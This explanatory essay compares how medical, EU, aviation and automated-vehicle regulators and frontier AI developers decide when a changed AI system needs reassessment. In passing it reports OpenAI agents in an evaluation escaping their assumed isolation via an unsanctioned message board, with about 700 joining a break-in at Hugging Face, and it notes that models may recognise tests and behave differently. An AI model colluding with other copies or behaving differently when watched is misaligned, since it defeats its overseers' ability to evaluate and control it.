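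Some practices from fatigue work also apply to AI models. Engineers measure an inspection method's probability of detection on cracks of known size, and an owner can test a monitor similarly by adding artificial shifts of known size to old data. The owner should also compare live inputs with the data behind the original approval, rather than with last month's. If the share of high blood test results starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point a month, month-to-month comparisons might miss the change, even though the share will double in 20 months.

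## Approving a regulated AI product again after a change

An owner who finds that a model has become less accurate can retrain it, restrict its use or stop using it. If the model is part of a regulated product, the law determines which of these steps need approval. It also determines whether anyone has to act when the model stays the same but the conditions it operates in change.

| Product | The company changes the model | The model stays the same but its setting changes |
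|---|---|---|
| US medical device | New submission if the change is significant, unless an approved plan covers it | New submission only if the intended use changes |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | New assessment if the change is substantial, unless the first assessment covered it | New assessment only if the intended purpose changes |
| Aircraft | Approval of the design change | New safety assessment for a new type of aircraft, but usually nothing for new routes |
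| Automated vehicle in California | Usually no federal approval beforehand | State approval before the vehicles leave the approved conditions |

Only the Californian rules tie re-approval to the setting in which the product operates. The other three mostly tie it to changes a company makes to its product or the product's stated purpose, so an unchanged model can be exposed to new conditions without anyone having to file anything.

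### Change plans for US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily have such an effect. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes over time, manufacturers generally lock their models after approval. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

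A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea to an FDA proposal in 2019, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it.
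- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the manufacturer only has to document the change. The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts.

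One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained model then passes if the lower 95% confidence limit on its sensitivity is above 87%. If it detects 450 of 500 emergencies, its measured sensitivity is 90% and the limit is 0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500), or 87.8%, so it passes. If it detects 180 of 200, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the limit is 86.5%, so it fails.

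The example compares the retrained model with the original device, so small losses cannot add up as they can under the US nuclear rules. If each update's sensitivity only had to be within 3 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower it from 90% to 75%.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated model had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients, because a good overall result can hide worse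 performance in a small group.

### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. With few exceptions, the FDA also expects a plan to stay within the device's indications for use, which state the condition and the patients the device is for. Each change has to be specific enough to test.

In another of the FDA's examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan allows new smartphones and tablets with cameras that meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can therefore add two phones after testing them, but needs a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera, because the plan does not cover one. It also needs a new submission for a version that patients use themselves, because even if the model analyses the image equally well, a patient may misunderstand a result that a doctor would question.

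A planned change can also require a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In an FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had specified. The manufacturer then needs a new submission even if the retrained model is better. This is sensible because a manufacturer that could choose the reference standard after seeing the results could probably find one that its model passes.

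### Few plans, and no duty to use them

Few manufacturers have obtained a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. About 12 of those 43 were missing information on at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

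*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share of devices with plans, 28 of the 168 authorised in 2024 (16.7%). If both counts were right and covered the same kinds of device, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had plans. The two studies probably selected devices differently, so their percentages do not show a trend. But in both, more than four in five devices had no plan.

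A manufacturer does not have to make every change in its plan, and the FDA does not treat skipping one as a deviation. A company could therefore have permission to retrain its model for new scanners, see accuracy fall on those scanners, and leave the model unchanged without breaking the plan.

Other rules also do little to reveal a gradual decline in accuracy. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture this decline because it is not a reportable event. In nonbinding guidance on change plans, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor real-world performance, how they will notice changes in groups of patients, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. A separate 2025 draft discusses monitoring plans to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

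In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky unless monitoring became compulsory, because the present system leaves much of it to the manufacturer.

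### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to check it. The provider, usually its developer, must put the device through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change made after the device goes on sale is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the device's intended purpose.

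The exception for planned changes works much like the FDA's plan. The provider defines the changes during the first assessment and records them in the technical documentation. But according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed that record must be. A statement that the provider will retrain its model on newer data would give an assessor nothing to check. Until there is clearer guidance, a provider would be wise to name the data, tests and pass marks, as the FDA recommends.

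The same paper notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules. A company may therefore have to judge the same update under two definitions and could reach different answers.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applies its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company planning a release near any of these dates should check the latest text of the Act.

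A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave an ageing model alone even when retraining would make it safer.

### Why aviation separates fixed models from learning ones

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguished "learned" models, which engineers finish training before use, from "learning" models, which keep changing in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained in advance.

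In aviation, a type certificate covers one design, and each aircraft has to match it. Suppose each of 100 aircraft carries a model that adjusts itself every day. After 30 days, the fleet has used 3,000 versions, none of which engineers tested. A fault in one aircraft would reveal little about the other 99, and accident investigators would have to recover the exact version that was running at the time.

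A fixed model avoids these problems but cannot adapt to new conditions by itself. Engineers can still collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a design change. This is slower than learning in the air, but every aircraft then flies with a tested version.

The FDA is more open to models that change in service. It will consider plans for automatic updates, and for updates that differ between hospitals, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. Allowing such updates is easier to defend when a clinician reviews each output, as with the ventilator software, where a healthcare provider enters the recommended settings. A pilot, by contrast, may have only seconds to notice that a model has begun to behave differently.

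### New cities and roads for automated vehicles

US federal law does not require approval before an automated vehicle goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights much more thoroughly than driving software. If a safety defect appears later, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, often through a software update.

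California adds a permit for the operational design domain. A company applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the areas, roads, speeds and weather in which its vehicles will drive, and names conditions they cannot handle. It has to certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain, and provide test evidence. It needs the DMV's approval before adding a city, faster roads or fog. To charge passengers for driverless rides, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews its passenger safety plan.

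In November 2025 the DMV approved Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to operate in a much larger area that includes Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo had to apply because it was changing where its cars would drive, whether or not their software had changed. A similar rule for the Key Bridge would have required someone to check the piers before larger ships used the channel.

Limiting approval to specific operating conditions works only for conditions that the permit describes. Waymo, for example, recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could drive them past stopped school buses. Checking a map, a speed limit and a list of permitted weather would not have revealed this fault, because a school bus can stop on almost any street inside an approved area. Regulators therefore need evidence of how a product behaves within its approved conditions, as well as control over what those conditions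 are.

### One scan reader in a new hospital

The medical rules are easiest to compare using one example, a hypothetical model that flags possible lung cancer on chest scans of adults. Its manufacturer tested it on one make of scanner, and a hospital elsewhere now wants to use it.

| Change | US rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital, same make of scanner, same model | No new submission | No new assessment |
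| New make of scanner that the plan covers | The manufacturer tests it under the protocol, updates the labelling and documents the change | No new assessment if the first one covered the change |
| New make of scanner with no plan | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose |
| Model retrained for this hospital's patients | No new submission if the plan allows local updates and the manufacturer follows it | No new assessment if the first one covered the retraining |
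| Manufacturer offers the model for children | New submission | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to an AI product takes on the provider's duties. Before retraining a model on its own scans, the hospital should therefore check whether the provider's documentation covers that change.

The change in the first row is the easiest legally, but it may still be dangerous. The new hospital could have older patients or technicians who use different scanner settings. Suppose the model found 92% of cancers in the manufacturer's tests but finds only 80 of 100 cancers at the new hospital. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large, yet the change requires no new approval that would reveal it.

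Waiting for 100 new cancers could also take too long. If 2% of scans show cancer and the hospital does 50 scans a day, it would need 5,000 scans, which would take 100 days. The hospital could get an answer much sooner by running the model on its archived scans for which doctors already know the outcome. A manufacturer that sells to many hospitals should offer this check before the model affects any patient's care.

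### Which parts of an assurance case to reopen

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be "this model is safe for reading adult chest scans on this scanner". More specific claims support it, and test results or other records support those. After a change, engineers need to know which claims still hold.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to reopen only part of the assurance case. When developers first write the case, they identify the assumptions its validity depends on and build a monitor for each. When a monitor raises an alarm, people who understand the argument assess which claims the change affects. They then decide whether to restrict the system's use, retrain the model or revise the argument.

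One of their examples shows how a claim can fail without any change to the model. An object classifier is right 87% of the time, and the assurance case assumes that it meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours. If the accuracy applies equally to those objects, it misclassifies one about every 77 hours. If the objects become twice as common, it misclassifies one about every 38 hours, so the claim about risk no longer holds even though the accuracy test is still valid.

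For the scan reader, suppose the manufacturer adds a new make of scanner and retrains part of the model.

| Claim | Evidence that can stay | What the manufacturer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements are right | The hazard analysis, if the patients and the doctors' use of the results are the same | A check that the new scanner brings no new hazards |
| The data represent the intended use | Records of the old scans and their labels | Collection and labelling of scans from the new machine |
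| The training method is sound | Records for the parts of the model that stayed fixed | Records for the retrained parts |
| The model is accurate enough | The test design and pass marks | Tests on both makes of scanner |
| The model works in the hospital's systems | Tests of unaffected connections | Tests with the new scanner's software |
| Monitors will detect a later change | The reasons for each monitor | Alarm thresholds for the new mix of scans |

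Developers are least likely to save effort on the accuracy tests. Even if they freeze most of a neural network and retrain only some layers, every output may still depend on the retrained layers. A model that improves on the new scanner may get worse on the old one. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes in training data can have unpredictable effects, and that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that developers retrain in steps.

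Manufacturers also have no guidance yet on when to collect more data, relabel existing data or narrow the system's permitted use. If a hospital's new scanner handles only a few scans a day, narrowing the use is probably the best choice. The manufacturer keeps the original model and almost all of the evidence for it, and the hospital sends those few scans to a radiologist, who reads them without the model.

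A well-organised case makes these choices easier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording what each component assumes about its inputs and what requirements its outputs should meet, and keeping versions of that record as the model, data and operating conditions change. The record would serve the same purpose as the statement of limits that investigators recommended after the Ariane 5 accident.

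### Can approval become continuous?

Reopening a safety case by hand takes time, and a model's surroundings may change again before the engineers finish. Supporters of continuous assurance want to update the case with live evidence while the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that detects traffic cones around roadworks.

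They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the formulas are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96, a disbelief of 0.04 and almost no uncertainty. The method then adds some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data. In use, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half the nearby cones. Nine good frames and one failure give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method combines these values with the earlier ones. Belief rises gradually with good frames but drops immediately after a failure.

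This could help a fleet operator restrict a system within minutes instead of waiting for an annual review, and regulators could later examine how the operator responded. But a badly chosen threshold can make the result misleading. If every frame contains ten cones and the detector misses four, the monitor never records a failure, so belief in the claim would rise even though the detector now finds only 60% of cones, compared with 96% in the original test.

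The simulation also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of frames are independent, but a car may see the same cones in several groups. They acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and that the method depends on accurate data. Their results show that the calculation works as designed, but they do not show that it would make a real fleet safer.

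Evidence from wider practice is also thin. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and govern AI in use. Some of these turn legal and safety requirements into automated checks that block updates that fail them. Many studies offered designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them over long periods in real operation. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set, but this is unlikely to account for the shortage of long-term trials.

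Frequent automatic approval also needs a better test than occasional approval does. Suppose 10% of a developer's updates would make a system less safe, and an automatic test catches 95% of those. With one update a year, the chance of releasing an unsafe update that year is 0.5%. With one a week, the chance of releasing at least one is about 23%, if the updates are independent.

Letting software automatically restrict an AI product is easier to justify than letting it approve one. If monitoring software wrongly returns an AI scan reader to its previous version, the hospital loses an improvement for a few days, but if it wrongly approves a worse version, patients may go without treatment before anyone notices. Until there are long trials in real use, companies should let software block updates and restore earlier versions, but have a person review the evidence before a new version reaches patients,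 passengers or other road users.

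## General-purpose AI models given new tools, users and longer tasks

Medical device rules depend on a stated purpose, which a regulator can compare with a new use, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. The same model may answer a schoolchild's question, rewrite a company's software over two days, or run as a thousand copies in a research laboratory. Its closest equivalent to an operating envelope is the set of conditions under which its developer tested it.

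### Five conditions outside the model

A developer or customer can change at least five of these conditions without altering the model. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | In the safety tests | In later use | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model only writes text | It runs programs and makes payments | A person sees each mistake before it does harm |
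| Computing time per task | One minute | Ten hours | Tasks that the model failed are beyond its ability |
| Length of a conversation or run | 20 steps | 2,000 steps | The safeguards work from start to finish |
| Copies working together | 1 | 1,000 | One copy's errors stay separate from another's |
| Users | 10,000 screened testers | 100 million people | Hardly anyone tries to misuse the model |

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A test with one attempt would usually make it look harmless. But a user who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one success, which they can use if they recognise it.

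The length of a run has a similar effect. If a model makes a serious error once in 1,000 steps, a 20-step run has a 2% chance of containing one and a 2,000-step run has an 86% chance. Both calculations assume that attempts or steps are independent. A model that keeps repeating the same approach would be less likely to succeed at least once in 50 attempts than the formula predicts.

The number of users changes the risk even if the model behaves identically for everyone. If one person in 100,000 would seriously try to misuse the model, a group of 10,000 testers has about a 10% chance of including such a person. A group of 100 million users would include about 1,000.

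The number of copies of a model running together also matters, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this. OpenAI's assumption that the copies were isolated failed during the evaluation itself, before anyone could use the results to approve anything.

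### What researchers have measured

Tools can greatly improve the performance of an unchanged model. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model correctly answered 88.9% of the questions in a difficult American school mathematics competition without tools, and 98.4% when it could run Python programs. Its error rate fell from 11.1% to 1.6%. The competition's questions suit a computer unusually well, so tools may help less with other tasks.

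More computing time can also raise a score. In *s1*, a paper from January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on an earlier year of the same competition rose from 50% to 57%. That year's papers had only 30 questions, so the gain was about two more correct answers. Today's models are far stronger, but the experiment still shows that a score can depend on a setting outside the model.

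A developer can therefore underestimate a model by testing it badly. In a review of its first year of safety testing, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some evaluations in 2024 had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. If a developer underestimates a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, it will set safeguards that are too weak. Underestimating a pipe's strength is safer, because the engineer will set the pressure limit lower than necessary.

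Evidence about safeguards in long conversations is less precise. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. For example, the model might respond properly when a user first mentioned being in distress but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI did not publish failure rates by conversation length, so nobody outside the company could work out what the length limit should be.

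Better data exist on ordinary performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several messages. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Most of the drop came from less consistent answers rather than a loss of ability. The experiment did not measure safeguards, but it is a good reason to doubt that a single-message test predicts behaviour later in a conversation.

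### What the EU code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

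The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, including through new tools or more computing time;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

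This is broader than the Act's substantial modification test for high-risk systems, because a change of use can be enough even if the model and its stated purpose stay the same.

The deadline for a new assessment and report depends on who makes the change. A developer that plans to let its model make payments has to finish both before releasing that feature. If customers start running the model for ten hours at a time with their own tools, the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish them after becoming aware of the problem. The code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and tools have not changed.

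Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. The chapter's weak point is the word "material", which is open to interpretation, like "significant" in the U.S. Air Force's recertification rule. Doubling the computing time per task might be material for one model but not for another, and the developer is the first to decide whether it is.

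### The developers' own triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies when Anthropic discovers that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of serious misaligned behaviour or automated research than those earlier models. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

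Neither event clearly covers giving new tools to a model that is already public. But one of the policy's thresholds depends partly on use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have at least moderate ability to act independently and covertly. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if a company gave it more access. The next regular report should cover that change, but that report may be up to six months away.

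OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with such changes more directly. It covers new frontier models and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, as well as existing models when a significant change in deployment conditions, such as a major new feature, means that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. This is similar to how nuclear engineers check whether a change is "bounded" by an existing analysis. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a second document that relates its practices to EU and Californian rules.

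Google DeepMind assesses a model before its first external release and again after a meaningful jump in capability, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the framework's third version. The current version is 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Because reassessment depends on a jump in capability, it would account for new tools only if the assessors tested the model with them.

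| | What triggers a new assessment | Deadline | Safety buffer | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A material change in abilities, tools, computing time or use, or a serious incident | Before a deliberate change goes on sale, otherwise a reasonable time; usually every six months for top models | A margin suited to the risk, with no fixed figure | The developer, then the AI Office |
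| Anthropic | A significantly more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | 30 days for the internal model; regular reports every three to six months | No fixed figure since 2024 | The chief executive and a responsible officer, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent or a significant change in deployment conditions | Before release, or during development at the highest level | Tests that approximate the most an attacker could get from the model | An internal advisory group and company leaders |
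| Google DeepMind | A first external release or a meaningful jump in capability | Before a first release | An alert level set below the dangerous one | Internal councils |

The entry on Google DeepMind's buffer comes from version 2.0 of its framework, and the entry on its councils comes from a comparison, *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025).

All three companies have had to decide what to do when tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the inconclusive Astra result and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen its safeguards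 throughout training.

Anthropic had taken a similar step earlier. In February 2026 it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so involved more subjective judgement than it wanted. It therefore published sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they had crossed the threshold. Publishing a report when a test is inconclusive is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a poor test would count in the model's favour.

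### How a safety buffer depends on the rate of progress

Anthropic once used a numerical buffer. Its 2023 policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model's "effective compute" was still one-sixth of a dangerous level. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic had to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. The effective compute of a model that had only just passed could therefore quadruple before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

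The method resembles an inspection interval and is just as sensitive to a change in speed. Suppose a developer keeps a sixfold buffer and tests every six months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold between tests, well within the buffer. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year (9 × 9) and ninefold between tests, so a model could pass one test and be well past the dangerous level by the next.

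In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it might test more often or move the alert level if progress made its buffer inadequate. Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the buffer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* that followed, which Anthropic has since replaced, let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. This criterion was more honest than a figure nobody could support, but it gave outsiders much less to check.

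The present policy has no general buffer, and a threshold without one leads to arguments about small differences. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Its August 2026 report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

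With the ninefold baseline above, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is likely to be accurate enough to distinguish the two. An engineer whose imprecise gauge showed a pipe at 98.5% of its pressure limit would act as if the pipe had reached the limit.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner points out that much of the evidence for faster progress arrives late, so waiting for it could delay a safety decision until after the acceleration. Anthropic had acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. Acting on a forecast was therefore reasonable, but the company has not published enough of the forecast for others to judge it.

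### Who checks the developers

If a risk report covers a model above that threshold and the public version omits important evidence, Anthropic must give the full report to at least one outside reviewer. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside reviewer METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In 2025 METR had also reviewed a report that Anthropic meant to apply to future models within a stated scope (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Like an operating envelope, a stated scope lets a reviewer check whether a new model or use falls outside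 it.

METR has also had continuing access since October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. SecureBio, one of the evaluators with less access, reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

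An outside assessor may be given evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain that they depended on redacted material. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than having to trust only the developer's.

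OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. The other two have fixed terms:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models undermine their developers' controls, including when OpenAI uses them internally (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
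- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Fixed-length placements also make changed conditions harder to detect, because assessors cannot see how the company uses the model after they leave.

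Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Google's own framework is weaker on independent evaluation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the framework's April update with stronger security standards, but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

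Developers still choose their evaluators and can rewrite their policies. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever competitors did, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right to want these in law, because an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill for access is in a difficult position when the findings are bad.

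### Does testing beyond expected use provide a margin?

Developers already test models under harsher conditions than they expect most users to create. OpenAI tries to test with the strongest tools and settings an attacker could use, and Google DeepMind adds tools and supporting software so its tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. Supporters can compare this with testing a pipeline above its operating pressure.

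The comparison works well for some claims about inability. Suppose testers give a model ten hours, 100 attempts and every available tool, and it never completes a dangerous task. A user with one hour, ten attempts and fewer tools is then unlikely to succeed with the same model. The harder test covers the milder case, provided the testers used the time and tools competently. More attempts also give a tighter statistical bound on the success rate.

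Testing a model for ten times as long as it normally runs does not necessarily provide a tenfold safety margin. Nobody has the equivalent of a stress-life curve for computing time, tools, copies and users together, or an agreed unit for adding them up. There is therefore no standard way to tell whether a model with a web browser and one hour is under more "load" than one with ten hours and no browser. Effective compute measures a model's training, so it does not change when a customer connects the model to a bank account.

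The missing curve would matter less if a model's abilities always rose smoothly. In 2024 Anthropic judged that its lack of a reliable buffer posed minimal risk, partly because models were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. As with the pipes at Quad Cities, a few mild readings can precede a sharp rise. Raising limits in stages, as reactor owners do, would help only if developers measured the right behaviour at each stage.

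Claims about good behaviour are harder to support than claims about inability. A model that behaves safely in a ten-hour test may still behave badly in a ten-minute conversation with a different kind of user, because the test did not cover that kind of user. The August report also lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Unlike steel in a pressure test, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so it could pass a very severe test and still be unsafe in use.

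Testing beyond expected use is worth doing, but developers should describe the result as a tested range rather than a safety factor. For each model, they could publish the longest run, the largest computing budget, the tools, the number of cooperating copies and the kinds of user that their tests covered. If the tests stopped at 100 copies and a customer wanted to run 1,000, the developer and the customer would both know that the tests did not cover the new use, though neither could calculate how much more dangerous it was.
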